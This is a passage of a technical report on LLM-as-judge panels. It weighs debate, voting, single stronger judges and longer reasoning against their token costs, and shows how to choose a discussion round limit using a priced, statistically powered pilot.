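The deep procedure gives each answer a single advocate. After every round, the judge scores both sides and gives feedback, and each advocate writes a new argument responding to the feedback and to its opponent. This can last five rounds, which is four by this report's count because the first consists of opening arguments. The jury then votes as before.

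A "budgeted stopping" rule can end a deep debate early if the gap between the two sides' scores stops changing or the debate exceeds a limit on tokens or rounds. If the judge scores the sides 95 and 87 in one round and 97 and 88 in the next, the gap has grown only from 8 points to 9, so another round would probably not change the winner.

The table shows agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. GPT-4-Turbo played every role.

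| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5 | 850 |
| Chan and colleagues' discussion | 78.2 | 2,800 |
| D3, breadth | 85.1 | 3,050 |
| D3, depth | 86.3 | 4,650 |

Breadth added 12.6 points to the single judge's accuracy for 2,200 tokens, or about 175 tokens per point. Depth added another 1.2 points for 1,600 more tokens, or about 1,300 per point. On 80 questions, a 1.2-point gain could come from a single verdict. But depth led by similar margins on the paper's two other benchmarks, one of which has 3,436 comparisons, so its advantage is probably real.

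Deep debates averaged 2.71 rounds by the paper's count, and 58% ended by the second round. Forcing them to continue changed only 6% of verdicts, mostly ties.

Some figures in the paper's text don't match its table. According to the text, depth uses 4.65 times as much compute as a single judge and 42% more than breadth, but the token counts give 5.5 times and 52%. The text also says that early stopping preserved 92% accuracy, but the table gives 86.3%, and that depth improved on breadth in 28% of cases, although breadth was wrong in only 14.9%.

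Most of the improvement came with the larger jury. Accuracy rose 8.8 points, from 72.5% with one juror to 81.3% with five, and giving the five jurors personas raised it to 85.1%. The single judge also scored 72.5%. If the one juror read the advocates' arguments, the arguments alone didn't improve accuracy. If it didn't, the 8.8 points combine the effects of the arguments and four more votes. Testing five jurors without advocates would settle this, but Harrasse and colleagues don't report such a test.

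The token counts also look too low. Five jurors who each read the question and both answers would use about as many tokens as five single judges, or 4,250. That is more than the table gives for the whole broad procedure, so D3 probably uses more tokens than reported.

The paper includes a proof that adding parallel advocates widens the score gap between a good answer and a bad one when each side gets its best advocate's score. The proof assumes that the better answer benefits more from extra advocates, which isn't always true. Suppose every defence of the better answer scores 90, and each defence of the worse one scores 60 or 90 with equal chance. With one advocate a side, the average gap is 15 points. With three, the worse answer's best defence scores 90 seven times out of eight, and the average gap shrinks to 3.75 points. The case for more advocates therefore depends on the measurements.

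### How many judges are enough?

A peer panel may gain little from more than three judges. Hu and colleagues repeated their discussion experiment with 3 to 11 copies of Gemma-3-4B. The table shows accuracy averaged over their six benchmarks, and computational cost on JudgeBench calculated with the earlier formula.

| Number of judges | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussion (%) | 61.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
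| Input tokens per round | 5,000 | 10,100 | 16,600 | 24,400 | 33,700 |

On every benchmark, the differences between panel sizes are within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues recommend seven judges, but their results don't show that seven are more accurate than three, and a round with seven needs more than three times as much input. They tested only this one small model.

Extra copies of the same judge add little because they repeat one another's mistakes. On LLMBar, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the correlation between copies' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula in the section on theory, seven copies with a correlation of 0.66 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and 40 copies to 1.5.

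Hu and colleagues' main results don't hold compute equal. On JudgeBench, a seven-judge panel that discusses for three rounds uses about as much compute as 40 separate votes, but they compared it with a vote of seven. With copies of one model, the other 33 votes would probably have changed very little, so the small gains from discussion might survive a comparison with a vote that uses the same compute. They would be less likely to survive a comparison with a better judge, if the same compute could run one.

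### Mixing different models

Different models share fewer errors than copies of the same model do, but they still share many. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In Kohli's panel of nine, the first five judges provided 90% of the independence of the full panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors overlap more.

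A mixed panel can also be worse than its best member. Kohli's best single judge beat the full panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of four datasets and tied with it on the fourth. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Someone has to label a sample of items to find out which judge is best, but using one good judge then takes a ninth as many calls as using the panel.

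*SynthAVE* (2026) is a counterexample. Its panel checked product labels for online shops and outperformed every individual judge, even though its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing judge. The gap was much smaller in Kohli's data (0.44 within families and 0.39 between them), and the three most similar pairs each contained judges from different companies, so choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

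In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) mixed two models within a discussion by choosing at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B for each call. The table shows their average results across seven question-answering benchmarks with Du and colleagues' discussion design.

| Method | Calls | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o-mini answer, step by step | 1 | 79.0 |
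| Vote of GPT-4o-mini answers | 6 | 80.4 |
| Discussion, GPT-4o-mini only | 6 | 77.7 |
| Discussion, Llama-3.1-70B only | 6 | 74.9 |
| Discussion, both models | 6 | 80.0 |

Discussion between mixed models was 2.3 points more accurate than discussion using the better model alone, but only as accurate as a plain vote of the better model. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of calls roughly equal, though the discussion probably used more tokens. But the vote had an advantage because its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and adding that instruction to the discussion raised its accuracy too.

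Debate did worse in a test closer to grading. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) tested six pairs of models on finding errors in other models' work, such as maths problems that broke the requirements. The score, F2, penalises missed errors more than false alarms. With four of the pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone. Some debaters misled the judge with overconfident rhetoric. Only a collaborative format called ColMAD beat the stronger model on average. The debates also had an advantage in the comparison because they used more tokens than the single model.

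### Discussion against an equally expensive vote

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) found discussion and voting about equally accurate when both used the same number of tokens. On a task where both were right about 94% of the time, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.7 points across six token budgets and was always within the margin of error. Both were also more accurate than a single long chain of reasoning, so the benefit came from having several answers, whether or not the models read each other's.

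Two methods with the same token limit can use very different numbers of tokens. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi allowed a vote of three and a two-model debate 960 output tokens each. On questions that require combining facts, the debate used about 20 times as many tokens as the vote, which may explain its 3.4-point lead with Llama 3.1 8B. On grade-school maths, the debate also used more tokens, but the same model scored 60.7% with the debate and 83.3% with the vote.

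*PACE* (2026) summarizes several other audits from that year that reached similar conclusions. Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models 5,500 times and found that debate often matched or did worse than a majority vote when both could generate the same amount of text. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of models with tools. They found that using several models helped less as the single model improved, and hurt once that model was right more than about 45% of the time. Most useful graders are right much more often than that, though these audits didn't test grading.

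### A stronger judge, or a cheap one asked several times

The best cost comparison for judges comes from a study without discussion, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026). It used RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four responses to each of 1,753 prompts and must give the best one the highest score. Lail and Markham compared the score from one call with the average score from eight, and also tried adding a one-sentence criterion to the prompt, such as an instruction to check that the mathematical reasoning is valid. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models with hidden reasoning turned off.

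| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one call | 71.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one call, with criterion | 74.7 | about 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight calls | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight calls | 79.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight calls, with criterion | 81.5 | about 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, eight calls | 81.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight calls, with criterion | 83.6 | 5.3 |

Eight scores from the small model were 7.5 points more accurate than one call to the large model and cost slightly more. The cost stays low because one request returns all eight scores, so the provider charges for the input only once. The first three scores produced most of the gain from repeated scoring. Adding the criterion raised accuracy by about two more points at almost no extra cost.

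A panel that chooses between A and B should gain less from extra calls. Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error, and the large model's scores tied on 20.4% of items with one call and 4.5% with eight. If guessing had broken half of those ties correctly, one call would have scored about 82% and eight calls about 84%. Much of the gain therefore comes from breaking ties between whole-number scores.

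Asking the same judge again also can't remove a consistent mistake. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that repeated judgments kept reducing random variation but did not remove bias. If a judge picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time when that answer is wrong, collecting more votes from it makes the wrong verdict more likely. A stronger judge might not make that mistake.

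D3 gives a rough idea of how much a stronger model helps. With Llama-3-70B, a single judge scored 68.3% and the broad procedure 73.9% on 100 MT-Bench questions. A single GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 72.5% in the main test, so one call to the stronger model nearly matched the weaker model's broad procedure. Using more calls to weaker models can also make sense. In Lin and colleagues' safety grader, a debate between small models came close to a single GPT-4o judge at less than half the cost.

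At current prices, a single strong judge costs much less than a discussion. With the JudgeBench lengths and prices used earlier, one verdict per item from Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $16 per 1,000 items, while a vote and one round of discussion among seven Sonnet 5.5 judges costs $73, enough for four Fable verdicts on every item. Hidden reasoning would change these costs. No published test compares the accuracy of the two options, but anyone considering a discussion could compare them on a labelled sample.

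### Letting one model think for longer

Longer reasoning can also replace discussion, at least on some questions. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave one model a larger token allowance and told it to work carefully and check its answer. The paper compared this with three rounds of debate, and with models that revised their own answers without reading anyone else's. The table gives accuracy on hard general-knowledge questions, with tokens per question in brackets.

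| Model | One short answer | One longer answer | Self-correction | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3% (253) | 66.7% (619) | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| Ministral | 53.7% (786) | 70.0% (1,536) | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
| Llama | 46.0% (290) | 46.7% (1,408) | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

The longer answer beat debate with all three models, using less than a tenth of the tokens. On hard maths problems, debate was far more accurate with Qwen (58.8% against 43.5%), but the two methods were close with the other models. Because debate used far more tokens, its losses are stronger evidence than its win. The longer answer also had a different prompt, so its length may not fully explain its accuracy.

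How much reasoning helps a judge depends on what it is grading. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges of three sizes with reasoning on and off. Reasoning always used more tokens, and it helped most on maths and code, where a judge can check each step. On safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, because it brought in irrelevant considerations.

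A team with a very large number of items to grade can also train a model for the job. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a trained model with 8 billion parameters averaged 88.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 86.0% for a combined vote of several strong LLM judges. The vote was better on JudgeBench and on another test of correctness, while the trained model did better mainly on subjective preferences. The trained model needs only one short pass for each verdict, but training it requires a large set of human-guided preference labels.

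## How can a round limit be chosen for a particular grader?

A team can choose a round limit by running a labelled pilot with more rounds than it expects to need, then raising the limit as long as the errors each added round avoids justify the extra compute. The gain from later rounds is hard to measure because it is usually a point or less, and a pilot of a few hundred items can detect a gain of three points but not one that small.

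### One long run covers every shorter limit

The pilot needs a random sample of the items the grader will judge in practice. The team runs each item through four or five rounds, even if the judges agree sooner. After each round, it saves every judge's verdict, the token counts and the time taken. Most published accuracy curves level off before round 5, so running more rounds in the pilot is rarely worth the money.

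If the prompt doesn't tell the judges how many rounds remain, their vote after round 2 is the verdict that a limit of two would have given. A single five-round run, with votes recorded before the discussion and after each round, is therefore enough to compare every limit from zero to five. The same votes can be used to evaluate stopping at the first unanimous vote, or starting a discussion only when the judges disagree.

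Everything except the number of rounds should match the planned grader, including the judges' speaking order. When Ji tried all six speaking orders for a panel with three roles, accuracy on a set of scientific claims ranged from 73.2% to 81.2%. In *When Order Matters*, a stronger model had less influence on the answer when it spoke after two weaker ones.

### Putting a price on a wrong verdict

Let v be the cost of one wrong verdict in dollars. Another round is worth running if:

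v × gain in accuracy > added cost per item

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call v the "price of error", the amount a user would pay to avoid one error. They estimate it for medical diagnosis from malpractice suits, which cost about $500,000 each. Two-thirds of suits follow a real error, a doctor faces about one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, and about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a suit is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or 1 in 1,500, which makes the price of an error $333. This is probably too low, because it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

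For a grader, v depends on what happens after the verdict. Suppose one team uses a panel to sort customer-service replies, and a wrong verdict wastes six minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, so v is $3. Another team uses the same panel to approve replies about insurance claims, where a wrong verdict costs $50 on average. The table shows results from an invented pilot for both teams. Each round costs $45 per 1,000 items, as in the earlier estimate for seven Sonnet 5.5 judges.

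| Round | Accuracy (%) | Extra correct verdicts per 1,000 | Value at v = $3 | Value at v = $50 | Break-even v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | | | | |
| 1 | 82.5 | 25 | $75 | $1,250 | $1.80 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 8 | $24 | $400 | $5.63 |
| 3 | 83.5 | 2 | $6 | $100 | $22.50 |
| 4 | 83.5 | 0 | $0 | $0 | none |
| 5 | 83.4 | −1 | −$3 | −$50 | none |

The first team should stop after round 1, because round 2 would cost $45 and save $24. The second should allow three rounds. Neither team needs to know v exactly, since any value between $1.80 and $5.63 gives a limit of one round, and any value above $22.50 gives a limit of three.

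### The same calculation for the safety grader

The debate-based safety grader from Lin and colleagues is the published case best suited to this method, because the paper reports both agreement and cost for every limit from zero to five rounds. Each 0.01 gain in kappa cost about $13 per million responses in round 1, $39 in round 2 and $28 in round 3. Rounds 4 and 5 added cost and lowered agreement.

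Round 3 added more kappa per unit of cost than round 2, so deciding one round at a time can end the discussion too early. A team that accepts a cost of up to 0.35 per 0.01 of kappa would reject round 2 and never reach round 3. But the two rounds together cost 1.26 and add 0.038, or about 0.34 per 0.01, which the team would accept. It is safer to calculate the total value minus the total cost for every limit and choose the limit with the highest result.

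Gains in kappa are easier to weigh against dollars when converted into correct labels. If 29% of responses are harmful, as estimated earlier, and the grader flags about that share, 0.01 of kappa corresponds to about 0.4 correct labels per 100 responses. Each additional correct label costs about a third of a cent in round 1, a cent in round 2 and 0.7 cents in round 3. Almost any safety team would pay that, so with models this cheap, the round limit depends almost entirely on whether the gains in later rounds are real.

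### How many items the pilot needs

A pilot is much more informative when it compares rounds on the same items than when it uses a separate sample for each round. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, uses only the items that one round gets right and the other gets wrong.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, in which a new method corrects eight errors and introduces one. If the method made no difference, each of those nine changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would then happen 3.9% of the time, so the result is just statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

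To plan a pilot, let d be the share of items on which a round changes whether the verdict is right, and let g be the net gain. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of items, which in this notation is:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size g. Suppose a round corrects 3.5% of verdicts and spoils 2.5%, so d is 0.06 and g is 0.01. Then N is 7.85 × 0.0599 / 0.0001, or about 4,700 items.

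| Items whose correctness changes | To detect a 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,300 | 580 | 250 |
| 6% | 4,700 | 1,200 | 520 |
| 12% | 9,400 | 2,300 | 1,000 |

Most published tests are far smaller. The two main grading benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used, LLMBar and JudgeBench, have 419 and 620 pairs. If discussion changed the correctness of 6% of verdicts, the smallest gains these benchmarks could reliably detect would be about 3.3 and 2.7 percentage points. A published difference of one point on either is therefore weak evidence, though a gain that small may still be real. The pilot behind the four-round limit in *When Order Matters* had only 50 questions. If a round changed the correctness of six answers, all six would have to be corrections for the gain to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

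Other kinds of evaluation have the same problem. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculates that one of its comparisons, with 200 questions, could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item benchmark could not separate its top five systems, which were within 2.8 points of one another. On a public leaderboard that Kotawala checked, all seven comparisons with a gap of two points or less needed more questions than the benchmark had.

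A team can run a large pilot without labelling every item. When a panel chooses between two verdicts, items whose verdict stays the same don't affect the gain in accuracy, so people need to label only the items whose verdict changed. If 6% of 4,700 items change, that is about 280 labels. Running all 4,700 through five rounds would cost about $1,200 at the Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier. The people labelling shouldn't know which verdict came later. These labels measure only the difference in accuracy between two rounds, so the team still needs a labelled random sample to measure the grader's accuracy.

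Several things can push the required number of items up:

- **Wrong labels.** If 10% of the labels are wrong, regardless of the verdict, a one-point gain looks like 0.8 points and takes about 7,350 items to detect.
- **Several comparisons.** Testing five rounds against the initial vote gives chance five opportunities to produce a false positive. Testing each at the 1% level keeps the overall risk below 5%, but raises 4,700 items to about 7,000.
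- **Related items.** Responses to the same request tend to gain or lose together, so they carry less information than unrelated ones.

When items are related, the usual correction multiplies N by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items per group and r is the correlation within a group. Lin and colleagues' 11,100 responses come from 100 requests, or 111 per request. Even if r were 0.01, they would provide as much information as about 5,300 unrelated responses. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, grouping questions by subject raised the number of questions required from 432 to 13,621. A pilot should therefore use a few items from each of many prompts.

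A team with only 500 labelled items can still detect a large gain or loss in accuracy from round 1, but it will usually learn little about round 3. If the pilot shows a 0.5-point gain in round 3 and 6% of verdicts change, the 95% margin is about two points either way. At v = $3, the round isn't worth running even if the estimate is right, because it saves 1.5 cents per item and costs 4.5 cents. At v = $50, the round could save more than a dollar per item or lose about 80 cents, so it's probably worth buying more labels before deciding.

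### Choosing a limit and reporting its accuracy

The highest round score in a pilot is probably inflated by luck. Suppose rounds 1 to 5 are equally accurate and any two of them differ in correctness on 6% of items. In a pilot of 500 items, the best-scoring round will look about 0.9 percentage points better than it is, on average, which is as large as many of the gains in published comparisons.

Ji found that a small sample can mislead when choosing prompts for the GPT-5.5 panel. Two sets of prompts tied at 66.7% on 24 development items, then scored 59.2% and 50.8% on 120 new ones, where the original prompts scored 53.3%. The better set was the best of seven alternatives. Its lead over the original would arise by chance 1.6% of the time in a single comparison, but about 11% of the time after correcting for all seven. It gained a similar 5.0 points on another 120 items, which makes a real improvement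 more likely.

Repeated selection makes the problem worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that keep choosing their best-scoring version. After 19 generations, the gain measured on the items used for selection was too high by 10.8 points on average with the smallest item sets, and by 1.8 points with the largest. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), statistical corrections reduced inflated leaderboard scores, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

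The simplest way to avoid inflating the reported accuracy is to choose the limit on one part of the pilot and measure accuracy on another, keeping all responses to the same prompt in the same part. Lin and colleagues used the full set both to identify three rounds as the best limit and to report kappa at that limit. With 11,100 responses, this probably inflated kappa only slightly.

### When one kind of error costs more

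A safety grader that misses a dangerous response usually does more harm than one that flags a harmless response. A single v hides this difference, so the team should give each error its own price:

value of a round = (cost of a miss × misses avoided) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarms avoided) − added cost

A change that lowers accuracy can then still be worthwhile. On the Wikipedia claims in WiCE, Ji's panel was 2.0 percentage points less accurate than the single judge. It caught 4.1 points more of the unsupported claims but accepted 8.0 points fewer of the supported ones. The two systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, but it shows how the calculation works. Half of the claims were unsupported, so per 1,000 claims the panel caught about 20 more unsupported ones and wrongly rejected 40 more supported ones. Before counting its extra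 running cost, the panel would be the better choice for anyone who thinks accepting an unsupported claim is more than twice as bad as rejecting a supported one.

The answer also depends on how common each kind of item is. If only 10% of claims were unsupported, then for every 1,000 claims the same panel would catch about four more unsupported ones and wrongly reject 72 more supported ones. A miss would then have to be nearly 18 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the trade. A pilot with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items therefore needs reweighting to match the real mix before it is used to set a limit.

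Zellinger and Thomson also put a price on leaving an item undecided, which lets a team compare another round with a human review. Suppose the judges are still split after round 2, their majority is right 60% of the time on such items, and v, the cost of an error, is $50. Accepting the vote then costs an expected $20 per item. A reviewer who charges $5 and is right 90% of the time would reduce that to $10, including the fee. A third round would have to raise accuracy on those items from 60% to about 80% to match the reviewer's $10.

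### Deadlines

If delay costs a team money, the team adds that amount to the token cost of each round. In the earlier timing example, a round with seven judges takes 8.2 seconds on average. At $1 per minute, the delay costs about 14 cents per item, three times the 4.5 cents for tokens. With this added cost, the customer-service team in the invented pilot should hold no discussion, and the insurance team should stop after two rounds instead of three.

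Zellinger and Thomson found a similar effect when they compared slow reasoning models with faster ones on hard maths problems. If waiting was free, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20. If waiting cost $10 a minute, they were the better choice only once an error cost at least $10.

If the grader has a strict deadline, the team should look at the slowest discussions in its pilot, because the average time can be misleading. In the timing example, round 0 and two rounds of discussion take about 25 seconds on average, but 14% of items take 36 seconds because at least one judge is slow in all three stages. Those items would miss a 30-second deadline. When time runs out, the grader should return the vote from the last completed round.

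### When to repeat the pilot

A round limit that suits one judge model may not suit the model that replaces it. On JudgeBench, for example, discussion made Hu and colleagues' Gemini panel more accurate and their Llama panel less accurate.

The team should therefore repeat the pilot whenever it changes the judge model, and preferably after a major change to the prompt, the reasoning setting or the kind of items it grades. It can reuse the old items and their labels, but the new judges will change their votes on different items, and some of those will need labels for the first time. If only token prices change, the team doesn't need a new pilot because it can recalculate the cost of each round from its saved token counts.
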